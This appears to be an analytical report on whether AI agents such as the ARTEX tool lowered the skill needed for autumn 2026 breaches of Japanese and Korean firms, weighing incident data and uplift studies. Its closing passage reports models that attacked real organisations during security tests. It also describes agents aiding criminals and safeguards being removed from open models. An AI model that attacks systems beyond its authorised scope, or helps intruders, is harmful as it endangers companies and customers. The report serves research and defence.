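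In October, companies had more reason than usual to look for old break-ins. On 9 October the government urged businesses to check their access logs and their contractors (林, 2026, *国家サイバー統括室、不正アクセスによる漏えい事案受け注意喚起 「いつ攻撃受けてもおかしくない」*). A law that took effect on 1 October also requires designated companies in 15 infrastructure sectors to tell the government promptly about signs of an attack. Reports to the government do not go directly into CloudGate UNO's count, which covers public cases, but a company that monitors its systems more closely will probably find more incidents to announce. Transport and communications firms had 46 of the 114 incidents in October, as many as in the previous six months combined. CloudGate UNO suspected that attackers had hit systems those industries share, though the new reporting duty, which covers communications, may also have raised the number.

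Even allowing for these effects, attacks on Japanese companies probably did rise in October. As a rough estimate, if the share of supplier breaches in CloudGate UNO's count (27%) also applies to Trend Micro's, about 63 of the 233 incidents came through suppliers. The other 170 are almost twice September's total. For there to have been no real increase, about half of them would have to be newly discovered old break-ins, which is possible but seems like a lot.

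Among firms that help companies after a break-in, Sygnia said its October incident total was three times that of a year earlier, while some others stayed near last year's level, according to EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026).

### Official figures in Japan

Most official Japanese figures end before October, and their trends are mixed. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *サイト改ざんの報告、7〜9月は603件で前期の3倍超 JPCERT/CC四半期報告* that JPCERT/CC received 12,932 incident reports between July and September, 8% fewer than in the previous quarter. Over the same period, reports of website tampering more than tripled, from 181 to 603. Intruders have to get into a website to alter it, so this is one of the better signs that attacks on websites were increasing before October. But tampering with a website is different from stealing a customer database. In one case, intruders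 planted code on Japanese shopping sites, apparently to steal card details at checkout.

Japanese police recorded 123 ransomware cases in the first half of 2026, a record for a half-year, according to MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026). This was modestly above the 2025 average of 113 per half-year, based on the annual total of 226 in Particle.news' *Japan’s 2025 Cybercrime* (2026). Small and medium-sized firms' share of cases hardly changed, from 63% in 2025 to 64% in early 2026, based on the breakdown in ThreatCluster's *Japan Faces Record Ransomware Attacks in H1 2026* (2026).

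Small changes like this can depend on the counting method. In its annual review, Trend Micro counted 87 ransomware incidents in 2025, fewer than in 2024. In a separate tally, Trend Micro (2026) counted 105 organisations that had announced such attacks in 2025, slightly more than in 2024.

The broadest figures come from the government's privacy commission, which collects the reports that organisations must legally file when they lose personal data. It received 19,417 reports in the fiscal year to March 2026, down from 21,007, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* (2026). Many of these presumably involve ordinary mistakes, such as letters sent to the wrong address. But press attention should affect mandatory reports less than voluntary announcements. The commission's next annual figures will cover the autumn and will be a useful check on October's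 jump.

### South Korea's figures stop before the bank breaches

The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) received 1,236 reports of cyber incidents in the first half of 2026, about 20% more than a year earlier. Almost all of this increase, which Reuters cited alongside the Japanese figures, came from two categories. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, rose by 56.7%, and ransomware rose by 76.8%. The table combines the counts in ThreatCluster's *DDoS and Ransomware Attacks Surge in First Half of 2026* (2026) with those percentages and an earlier table from the law firm Shin & Kim.

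| Reports to KISA | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 238 | 373 | +135 |
| Ransomware | 82 | 145 | +63 |
| Everything else, including server hacking | 714 | 718 | +4 |
| Total | 1,034 | 1,236 | +202 |

Reports of server hacking, the category closest to the bank breaches, fell from 531 a year earlier. Denial-of-service attacks don't steal data, and they are a poor test of whether AI lowers the bar because people with no skill have long been able to pay someone else to carry them out.

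Reports of server hacking may have fallen partly because of how victims describe incidents. KISA's "other" category includes information leaks, so a company that finds its customer data for sale might report a leak without mentioning a hacked server. Reports outside the two growing categories stayed level overall, so those other than server hacking must have risen by about as much as server hacking fell.

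These figures end on 30 June, before the release of ARTEX and three months before Shinhan Bank reported its breach, so they cannot show whether AI helped anyone hack a bank in the autumn. They do provide a baseline, but it is unstable. Server hacking reports nearly doubled from 263 in the second half of 2023 to 504 in the first half of 2024, long before ARTEX existed.

The comparison period also matters. The 1,236 reports were 8.4% fewer than in the second half of 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea sees sharp rise in cyber-breach reports* (2026). That half-year's total was a record, set when major breaches had made companies more aware of the need to report incidents. The bank breaches may well have the same effect on companies in the second half of 2026.

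KISA and the science ministry released the 2025 totals on 27 January (Digital Today, 2026), so figures that cover the autumn will probably appear early in 2027. The wave could be hard to see even in those figures, because the 40 incidents that the financial regulator had counted by 5 November would add only about 3% to a half-year total the size of the last one, if the firms reported all of them to KISA.

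### New attackers or busier ones?

Suppose the totals for the autumn turn out to be high in both countries. They would still not show whether there were more attackers or busier ones, and the count also depends on two other things:

incidents counted = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × share made public

In an example with invented numbers, 100 experienced criminals each make ten attempts a month and succeed 5% of the time, causing 50 breaches. If AI lets them make twice as many attempts, they cause 100. The total would also reach 100 if the experienced criminals carried on as before and 1,000 beginners joined in, each making five attempts a month and succeeding 1% of the time.

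The number of attempts would help to distinguish busier criminals from an influx of beginners. The busier criminals make 2,000 attempts, while the criminals and beginners together make 6,000 and succeed much less often. Attempts that grow much faster than breaches would therefore suggest that beginners had joined, though not conclusively, because experienced attackers who use AI to try less promising targets would also fail more often.

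ThreatCluster reports that Japan's police saw an average of 13,687 suspicious access attempts per internet address per day in the first half of 2026, well up on the year before. But one automated scan can produce thousands of attempts, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people are involved. The count of roughly 1,000 suspected attack servers that JPCERT/CC found has the same problem, because one person can run many servers.

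Reported phishing in Japan fell to about 730,000 cases in the first half of 2026, while losses from online fraud rose by 45%, according to Adnkronos' *Ransomware Cases in Japan Hit Record High in Jan.-June* (2026). This looks more like criminals getting better at fraud than like AI bringing in many new foreign scammers by removing the language barrier, since new scammers might be expected to increase phishing reports. However, reports may also have fallen because victims are failing to recognise more convincing emails.

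The size of the victims may also indicate how experienced the attackers were. Companies with at least 1,000 employees made up about half of the October cases in CloudGate UNO's count, compared with about 30% in the previous six months. Nineteen of the October victims had at least 10,000 employees, compared with five in the previous six months combined. Beginners would probably get into small, badly protected firms first, so this is weak evidence that the attackers were experienced. But large companies also use more contractors and have more staff to search old logs, and a beginner whose AI agent tries every website it can find will hit some large companies too.

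Police records of who was behind the break-ins would be better evidence. If most suspects had no history of hacking and had used AI for the steps they could not do themselves, that would suggest the wave came from newcomers. If the same few groups kept turning up, with more victims each, that would suggest experienced hackers had become more active.

Most of the ARTEX consoles that researchers found online appeared only after the developer withdrew the tool in October. Several of the largest Japanese thefts were already public by 5 October, before most of these consoles existed. If new criminal users were driving the wave, break-ins should have kept rising through November as these consoles spread. To check this, analysts would need to sort incidents by break-in date, because announcement dates would mix November's break-ins with the backlog from the summer.

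## How the companies were breached and whether AI was needed

Incident counts don't show how hard each break-in was. If the companies had weaknesses that a beginner could have exploited with free software from ten years ago, the attackers may have used AI without needing it.

### Side systems in South Korea

Moon reported that several of the South Korean firms lost data through supporting systems, not their core banking platforms. These systems included the brokers' loan inquiry service and the staff mobile system that CrowdStrike described. The attackers' methods included SQL injection.

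Banks guard their core systems closely because an intruder there could move money. A page where brokers look up loan applications seems less important, but it retrieves customer records, so a flaw in it can expose them. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Moon that firms testing only their central banking system had left their other systems exposed.

There were probably many such firms. At the end of October, 김 reported that one in four financial firms had inadequate security. If the same is true of the roughly 580 firms that regulators set out to check, about 145 of them had inadequate security, nearly four times the 37 that had reported incidents by 5 November. Inadequate security doesn't always let an outsider in, but attackers would still have had many possible targets.

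None of this shows how hard the break-ins were. SQL injection can be easy or difficult. On some websites a free program finds a vulnerable field within minutes, while on others a filter blocks the obvious attempts and the attacker has to work out what will get past it. Bypassing the authentication at Shinhan Bank may also have been easy, if the developers left the login check off one page, or difficult, if the intruder had to combine several smaller mistakes.

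### Unlocked doors in Japan

Japanese victims have explained even less. Most of the announcements 瀬治山 reviewed gave too little detail to show how the attacker got in, so any general claim about weaknesses in Japan rests on a minority of cases or on what security firms have seen.

Those firms mostly point to systems that anyone on the internet can reach. TrendAI's *Deep Research* includes an analysis of 607 incidents that Japanese organisations announced between January and September 2026, and its main lesson is that protecting public-facing systems is important. Based on its work with victims, TrendAI also warns that an intruder who takes over a public web server can then damage the databases behind it.

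Paganini's conclusion that old systems and weak security were still key comes from Trend Micro's study of three attack servers. Trend Micro confirmed that attackers were using AI against Japanese organisations, but found that they still got in through exposed old systems and faulty settings, as they always had. Its researchers said "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", The Hacker News reported.

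The two operators who did most of the work themselves provide the clearest examples of break-ins that don't seem to have required AI. One got into a mapping server that still had its default password and took land and business records, Windows login details and email data. The other used published flaws in network equipment and passwords left in configuration files. These examples are weaker evidence about the third operator, whose 44 AI agents did nearly everything, because agents may be able to exploit weaknesses that the other two would have passed over.

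Some attackers in Japan were looking for less obvious weaknesses, including the site-specific flaws that 瀬治山 described. These attackers were probably not the three whose servers Trend Micro studied.

TrendAI has also written that there is still no confirmed case of AI creating a new kind of cybercrime, and that criminals are using it to make their existing methods faster, cheaper and larger in scale. AI could still be lowering the bar, because the people committing these crimes may be new to them.

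### Do weak defences explain the wave?

Masakatsu Morii of Kobe University, who has made the best-known case for blaming the defences, accepts that AI is a threat. But he told INTERNET Watch that it is hard to call it a major one if organisations deal properly with their weaknesses. News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise* reports that the hacking group Qilin ranks Japan's computer security among the worst in the world. Qilin has an interest in frightening its victims, but it also has more experience than most of testing their security.

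Every successful attack needs a weakness, as Morii says, so the presence of one doesn't by itself show that AI was unimportant.

His advice is also harder to follow than it sounds, because a "known" weakness can be either a specific flaw in a product or a general type of flaw. When researchers publish a flaw in a widely used product, its maker usually releases a fix that customers can install. SQL injection is known only as a type of flaw, so a company that wrote its own booking page has to discover for itself that the page is vulnerable, and no supplier will send it a fix. In the past, companies could often leave such flaws unfixed because few attackers looked for them. If AI agents now look for them, leaving them unfixed is more dangerous.

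Meyers's view combines the two explanations. He told Moon that "AI gave the attacker the ability to pull off these attacks", but that the attacks succeeded because of "no security and poor hygiene on those systems". Both statements can be true, because a break-in requires an opening and someone able to use it:

P(success) = P(the site has a usable weakness) × P(the attacker finds and exploits it)

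Morii's remedy reduces the first factor, and if that factor reached zero, nobody would get in, with or without AI. Meyers claims that AI raised the second factor for this attacker. Weak security and AI can both be necessary for a breach, so a company can reasonably blame its own security even if the breach would not have happened without AI.

The two parts of Meyers's explanation are in tension, though. The table gives invented chances of success for a beginner attacking three kinds of website.

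| Website | With older tools | With an AI agent | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a textbook flaw | 60% | 80% | 20 percentage points |
| Has a flaw that takes several adapted steps | 2% | 40% | 38 percentage points |
| Has no usable flaw | 0% | 0% | None |

AI lowers the bar most clearly in the middle row, where it takes a beginner from almost no chance of getting in to a real chance. In the top row, the beginner would probably have got in without AI. So the worse a company's security was, the less the attacker needed AI. If Meyers meant "no security" literally, the South Korean systems belong near the top row, and an old scanning program might have been enough to breach some of them.

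That would weaken but not refute CrowdStrike's judgement that this attacker probably could not have carried out the campaign without AI. Attacking several financial firms within a couple of weeks is harder than a single break-in, and the firms' systems may have differed. AI would have mattered if even a few of the targets fell in the middle row.

### TalkTalk, 2015

A well-documented attack on TalkTalk, a large British telecoms company, shows what young hackers could do before AI agents existed. Between 15 and 21 October 2015, they used SQL injection to steal the personal data of 156,959 customers. They could also see the bank account details of 15,656 of those customers.

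Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined TalkTalk £400,000 a year later, a record at the time. It found that the attackers got in through three web pages TalkTalk had inherited in 2009, when it bought the British business of the internet provider Tiscali. TalkTalk did not know that the pages were still there or that they led to a customer database. The database software was out of date, and a fix for the bug the attackers exploited had been available for more than three and a half years. Attackers had already used SQL injection against TalkTalk in July 2015, and there was another attack in early September.

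This is close to what Meyers described in South Korea. Companies and regulators tend to focus on the main systems, and the attackers found a neglected one connected to the same kind of data.

Several of the people convicted were in their teens. A boy from Norwich, then 16, used software that searches websites for weaknesses, found one at TalkTalk and shared it online. The youth court that sentenced him heard that attackers then targeted the site more than 14,000 times. He told the court he had been showing off to his friends. An 18-year-old from Wales took part in the hack and tried to blackmail the company. Two young men from Staffordshire also went to prison.

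The few young people who hacked TalkTalk by SQL injection had no language model, yet they took data on more customers than the first 16 South Korean firms lost combined. This counts against the claim that hacking a big company by SQL injection used to require experts.

But young hackers are not necessarily beginners. Prosecutors described the blackmailer as skilled, and the judge who sentenced the two Staffordshire men spoke of their extraordinary talent. Prosecutors and judges are not the best people to assess hacking ability, and a break-in that impresses them can look basic to a security engineer. Still, at least some of the group had been hacking for a while and knew other hackers.

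TalkTalk is also a single case, and it is famous because the attack worked. Nobody kept records of the teenagers who aimed the same kind of software at other companies in 2015 and failed. The case proves that people like these could succeed with older tools, but not how likely they were to succeed. TalkTalk's old pages also belong in the top row of the table. Many newer websites use ready-made components that guard against simple SQL injection by default, so a teenager with 2015 software would probably find fewer easy targets today.

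With the tools of the time, an attacker had to choose a website, find the pages worth testing and run a program that often had no buttons or menus. When the program reported a possible weakness, the attacker had to decide whether it was real and what to try if the first attempt failed. After getting in, the attacker had to work out which parts of an unfamiliar database were worth copying.

People who couldn't do all of this could get help from others, as the attackers did after the boy in Norwich published what he had found. Hacking forums therefore lowered the bar long before AI did. An AI agent can study a new website for each user, whereas a forum helps with those its members have already studied.

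### What AI adds to an old attack

The TalkTalk hackers attacked a company in their own country that operated in their own language. The person behind the South Korean bank attacks probably spoke Chinese, and the victims' systems were presumably in Korean. According to News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, language once made Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers.

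Language was only partly a barrier to SQL injection, since a patient foreign attacker in 2015 could have copied error messages and column headings into a free translation website. But an AI agent reads the page, the error and the database during the attack, without stopping to translate. Language matters more when the attacker has to deceive people, because a teenager in Norwich could not have written a convincing fake login page in Japanese in 2015. TECH+ reported that the AI platform on one of the servers Trend Micro studied could also generate forms and fake login pages in Japanese.

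An AI agent's persistence may matter more than language, because the agent keeps working as long as someone pays for its tokens. Hacking used to take time even for people with specialised knowledge, according to the Kyodo story in The Straits Times. Beginners needed longer and had less reason to expect success, so most presumably gave up.

An AI agent can also keep working on many websites at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one site in 50 has a flaw that can be found only by studying that site. A beginner who studies one site a day, five days a week, would need ten weeks on average to find a way in. If an agent needs three hours per site and the beginner runs ten at a time around the clock, they would get through 560 sites a week and find about 11 with such a flaw. The agent doesn't make the beginner better at choosing or understanding targets, but it spares them ten weeks of dull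 work.

Trend Micro's researchers also thought the main change was the number of attempts. According to The Hacker News, they wrote that the types of weakness were the same and that attackers could now try thousands at once. Scanners could already do that for published flaws, but agents can also do it for flaws unique to each site.

Some of the known targets look deliberately chosen, rather than found by trying every company. Almost half the targets of the first server that GMO's security arm examined were in one sector. An experienced criminal might focus on one sector because they know which data will sell, but a beginner might also do so after breaking into one company and deciding to try its competitors.

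Expert hackers also benefit from language help, persistence and extra targets. These advantages lower the bar only for people who previously lacked the knowledge or patience to do the work. There is little public evidence that any attacker in the wave fits that description, except the South Korean one.

### The breach at GMO Internet Group

In late October, attackers hit GMO Internet Group, the parent of the security firm that had found ARTEX in Japan. They breached Onamae.com Desktop Cloud, a GMO service that rents Windows servers to people who run automated currency-trading programs. *GMO asks Japan to use new cyber defence powers after hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the attack may have affected up to 26,739 servers. The attackers planted malware on some of them, which may have exposed customers' trading logins. From 21 October, customers reported trades they had not made.

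The attackers then demanded money. They threatened to keep placing orders through accounts at more than 70 brokers and currency-trading firms in Japan and abroad, to leak data and to launch a ransomware attack. GMO refused to pay and asked the police to investigate. It also asked the government to use new powers, in force since 1 October, that let the police and military break into attackers' servers and disable them.

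After GMO refused, the attackers published a customer's personal details, according to a cybersecurity company and others cited in Jiji Press' *Japan's GMO Internet Confirms Attacker Site Taken Down* (2026). GMO confirmed on 28 October that the attackers' website was offline. INTERNET Watch reported that Morii called the attack a new form of ransomware that takes customers' personal data hostage directly.

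On 25 October, GMO's chief executive, Masatoshi Kumagai, wrote that hackers the group employs to find weaknesses had already warned the team running the service about problems that needed fixing. He said the team had started work, but not thoroughly or quickly enough (岡田, 2026, *GMO熊谷代表「社内ホワイトハッカーが事前に指摘」も対策遅れ、国に「能動的サイバー防御」要請*). Kumagai said GMO had proceeded carefully because it had to weigh the fixes against keeping the service running and other priorities. He did not disclose what the problems were.

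The attackers claimed to have exploited basic mistakes in the service's settings, including an administrator account that all the servers shared. GMO has not confirmed this and has warned that anything the attackers publish may be partly false. The attackers also have a reason to make their victim look careless. If the claim is true, a competent person could have got in without AI.

Kumagai nevertheless presented the attack as a symbol of an age in which AI finds weaknesses and breaks in after a few simple instructions. He gave no evidence that the attackers used AI, as critics on social media pointed out, and many accused him of turning a management failure into a national problem, 岡田 reported. A company that has to explain a breach benefits from blaming it on a technological revolution, and GMO also has a subsidiary that sells protection against such attacks.

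The GMO breach is a difficult case for both Morii's advice and Kumagai's explanation. Morii's reassurance applies to organisations that deal with their weaknesses, but GMO did not fix its own in time even though it had skilled staff and a warning, and most companies have neither. If attackers are getting faster at finding weaknesses, companies face more risk during the weeks they spend weighing a repair against keeping a service running, whether or not AI played any part in this attack.

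The attackers' skill has to be judged from what they did, because GMO was still asking the state to trace their servers. Getting in may have been easy, but they knew what the service was for, went after logins that gave access to trading accounts, and combined unauthorised trades with several threats. This suggests they had experience of financial crime, or at least a plan. But the attacker in the South Korean bank case had to ask an AI model where people sell stolen data.

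## Other cases and controlled tests of AI help for unskilled attackers

Nobody has publicly identified the people behind most of the autumn breaches, so outsiders have to judge their skill from what they left behind. Other cases and experiments provide better evidence. Police in Japan have questioned teenage suspects, Amazon has read one attacker's notes on what went wrong, and researchers have given beginners hacking tasks with and without AI. This evidence makes it more believable that AI lowered the bar for at least one attacker in the autumn wave, mainly because AI agents can now help beginners much more than the chatbots of 2025 did.

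### Teenagers arrested in Japan

In December 2025, Tokyo police served an arrest warrant on a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack on the Kaikatsu Club internet cafe chain. He allegedly took about 7.25 million membership records with a program he had made using ChatGPT, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). That is about 15 times as many records as the 37 South Korean firms had lost by early November 2026. *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* reports that police later arrested a second suspect, an 18-year-old company employee who denied parts of the allegations.

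The boy from Osaka admitted the charges and told investigators that finding vulnerabilities in systems was fun. This suggests that he was already interested in hacking and perhaps had some practice, which would make him a poor example of an ordinary ChatGPT user who turned to crime.

In a second case, police suspect a 15-year-old of cancelling more than 46,000 subscriptions to Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. They said he found a flaw by analysing the service's network traffic, then used ChatGPT to develop a program that automated the attack, according to The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*. Automaton, a gaming news site, reports that he had been teaching himself to code since about the fourth grade, some five years earlier. When the company blocked him, he changed his internet address about 30 times and carried on.

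The police account is fairly good evidence of the boy's skill, because it draws on communication records and he admitted the allegations. It also suggests that AI made only a modest difference. He found the weakness himself, and after five years of coding he could probably have written a program to exploit it repeatedly without AI, though it might have taken longer.

The third group of teenagers needed less hacking ability. Two high school students and a middle-schooler allegedly bought other people's logins and credit card details and used them with an AI program to create Rakuten Mobile phone contracts. They sold at least 2,500 contracts for about 7.5 million yen ($50,000), according to VnExpress' *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts*. AI may have let them do something they could not have programmed themselves. But they had bought the stolen logins,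 so the case provides little evidence about whether AI helps beginners break into databases.

As with TalkTalk, youth is not the same as inexperience. The cases also cover only people who got caught.

### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

Amazon reported the best-documented case of a low-skilled attacker. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. In AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), Amazon's security researchers judged that the attacker was one person or a small group, probably wanted money, and had "low-to-medium" technical ability.

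The researchers had found the attacker's files on a publicly accessible server. The files included source code, attack plans written by AI, and notes on how the attacks had gone. According to the notes, the attacker repeatedly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated methods. The attacker could run standard hacking tools but could not fix an attack that went wrong or come up with a different approach, and usually moved on to an easier target.

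Such records of failure are better evidence of low skill than anything CrowdStrike has published about the South Korean attacker, because they show the limits of an attacker's ability.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and produce commands. In one case, they gave an AI model the complete layout of a victim's internal network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to get into more machines. The attacker stole complete databases of login details from several organisations.

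Getting through the firewalls was easy, however. The attacker tried commonly reused passwords on login pages that were open to the internet, and did not exploit any flaw in the FortiGate software. Criminals had programs for that long before they had language models. AI probably mattered more once the attacker was inside. Amazon thought that a campaign of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, but AWS sells security products and recommends several in the same post.

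In this campaign, the attacker had to carry out the AI's plans, and their main weakness was that they got stuck when a plan stopped fitting the situation. AI agents are meant to adapt in such cases, so someone with the same modest skills might have got further with ARTEX in the autumn than this attacker did in January.

### What Anthropic saw in 832 banned accounts

AI companies can see what attackers ask their models to do, which investigators usually can't. In 2026 Anthropic analysed 832 banned accounts for which it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. It found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations, and that the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones were working less well because AI can now link many parts of an attack.

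Attackers who used a coding agent such as Claude Code were no more or less dangerous than those who used a more basic connection to the model. The techniques they asked for were a better guide to how dangerous they were. Anthropic expects techniques to become less useful as a guide too, and thinks the most dangerous attackers will stand out by the software they build around a model to carry out a whole attack. Its main example was an espionage campaign it had disrupted in November 2025.

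ARTEX is software of this kind, and it was free. If building such a system used to take a capable attacker, a beginner could now start with one somebody else had built. This supports the idea that ARTEX lowered the bar, but only indirectly, because Anthropic was rating how dangerous the accounts were, and a beginner with good software can be as dangerous as an expert.

### Beginners with chatbots

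Measuring uplift requires comparing equally skilled people with and without AI, which none of these cases allows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the research organisation RAND to make that comparison for less skilled attackers. The resulting study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges included three attack chains, each covering an attack from beginning to end.

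Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. The researchers say their estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

That does not mean AI had no effect, because the trial was too small to measure a moderate one precisely. Suppose that half of the participants were novices, that about 39 of them had AI and 39 did not, and that around half completed the easiest chain. The standard error of the difference would then be:

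√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 39 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points

Under these assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the novices' 18-point gain would run from about −4 to +40 points, so the result would be compatible with AI having no effect or helping a great deal.

The gains for novices were largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and a reason to keep going. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), which followed only one beginner through hacking exercises over time, similarly found that an AI agent made it easier to start by giving the learner a structure to follow. Getting more people started could matter a lot for crime, even if most never finish a difficult attack.

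The trial may also understate the help that criminals had in the autumn. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The FBI saw no such resistance from the DeepSeek models that ARTEX users preferred. On the other hand, real beginners have to choose a target, avoid getting caught and find a way to profit, none of which the participants had to do. The risk of prison presumably also puts many beginners off.

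### The same challenges with an AI agent

Five months after the trial ended, RAND published a very different result for the same challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in AI fees. The researchers deliberately used simple prompts with no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

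This is the strongest controlled evidence that AI can lower the bar. In the trial, almost nobody without AI could complete the harder chains in up to eight hours. With an agent, someone with no hacking knowledge could apparently complete them in a few hours. In the uplift formula, a beginner's chance of success on these tasks rose from close to zero to close to one.

However, the researchers did not give the agent to a new group of beginners, so the study doesn't show how many would have managed to install and run it. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people would find this daunting but point out that a chatbot can explain how to do it. They also saw one AI model save time by building on progress another model had left on a target. If this happened often, some of the results are better than the agents would have achieved on a fresh system.

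A bigger limitation is that no security team was watching for intruders or closing holes during the attack. The targets were systems with known weaknesses, set up for someone to break into. RAND's researchers recommend that future tests include active defenders. But if Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike is right that the South Korean systems had "no security", RAND's undefended targets were fairly realistic.

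A large hacking contest produced contrary evidence. Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking exercises, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, across 36 challenges over three days. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that AI brought large productivity gains for experienced teams but weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. If that held for criminals, AI would widen the gap between experts and beginners.

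But the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and those that entered with agents may have differed from the rest in many ways. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* explains that the AI teams also had a person overseeing the agent. A beginner who interferes can make an agent perform worse. RAND's retest is better evidence about a beginner who leaves the agent alone. Neither study can establish how criminals actually use these tools, since only some will interfere.

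### Experienced testers with the model behind ARTEX

Claude Opus 4.6 is more expensive than the models most ARTEX users choose, so RAND's result may not apply to them. The model in the experiment by Yu and colleagues is a closer match. Participants used Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model CrowdStrike found ARTEX using in South Korea.

Of the 20 people with AI, 13 got into the internal part of the test network, compared with three of the 20 without it. Those with AI found an average of 15.3 genuine weaknesses, and those without it found 5.6. These are large effects for a cheap model, but all the participants had practical experience of penetration testing, and each group had only one person in the lowest of the four experience categories. The experiment therefore shows that the model makes trained testers much more productive, but it doesn't show how much the model helps beginners.

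The records of what participants typed give some idea of how a beginner might do. When the model reported that it had run out of ways in, one participant asked it to keep looking, and the model later reached the internal network. Another participant stopped after a similar report. A beginner could easily have asked the model to keep looking, because that took stubbornness rather than expertise. In another session, a participant noticed from experience that an attack was taking too long and asked the model to find out why, which a beginner might not have thought to do.

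People who stepped in more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70. Of two participants who each used roughly 500 million tokens of AI computing, one stepped in 14 times and scored 12 points, while the other stepped in 83 times and scored 135. Stepping in more often did not necessarily cause the higher scores, because good testers may have more to say to an agent, and a successful attack creates more decisions.

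When Yu and colleagues ran the agent on its own, it failed to get inside the network but found 22 weaknesses in the part that faced the internet. It scored 76 points, compared with an average of about 27 for the experienced testers who had no AI. A beginner who only gave the agent a goal might have got a similar score.

This fits the South Korean case better than the failure to get inside might suggest. If the loan inquiry service could be reached from the internet and gave direct access to customer records, the attacker didn't need to go deeper into the bank's network. A single run on a purpose-built network is weak evidence, though, and ARTEX might do better or worse than Claude Code with the same model.

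### Agents alone on simulated networks

AISI has tested many more models without human help. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test measures what it can do after getting in.

Some of the models AISI tested are available only through their developers, who can watch for misuse and ban users. Others have open weights, so anyone can download them, run them privately and remove their safeguards. The table combines results from two UK AISI publications with a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

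| Model | Open weights? | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | No | Completed 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | No | Completed 3 of 10 attempts |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Yes | Completed 1 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | Yes | Got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Yes | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely, and the difference between one success and three could easily be chance. But the gap between the best closed model and the cheap open ones is clear. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

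The gap was smallest on short tasks that test a single skill. On a set of 70 such tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models Claude Code used to solve RAND's challenges. An open model could probably have solved many of those challenges by the summer, a few months before the attacks on South Korean banks. This is an inference from two different sets of tasks, but it suggests that criminals could have gotten the kind of help RAND measured even if companies like Anthropic had blocked their access.

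Open models are also much cheaper to run. A long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts don't help much against a single network if the model always gets stuck at the same step. They are more useful to an attacker who is willing to break into any company, because some networks won't contain that step.

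UK AISI did not test DeepSeek v4.1-flash, so the results for V4-Pro, a related model, are only a rough guide to what ARTEX could do.

The assessment of Kimi K3 gives a better idea of which attacks the cheaper models can manage. TechInformed reports that the evaluators deliberately made the network vulnerable and gave the model its initial access. They found that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, according to a passage quoted by The Decoder. On 41 other tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks, the leading American models fully succeeded in 20, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 succeeded in none.

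That difference would matter to attackers who want to take over a well-maintained program. It matters less for SQL injection against a neglected website, which doesn't require a new way to take control of the software. The cheap models seem weakest at finding new ways to do that, which is the kind of work the autumn's data thieves needed least.

The simulated networks lack the alarms and security staff of a well-run company, so an agent can act conspicuously without consequence. They also leave out the first step of a real attack, getting into the network. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent could breach a bank. Stealing a customer list may take far fewer than 32 steps, so even an agent with a low score might be able to do it.

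### Models that entered real companies during tests

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that their models had attacked real organisations during security tests. Unlike the simulated networks, these accidents provide evidence of what agents do against systems that companies were running and had not prepared for a test.

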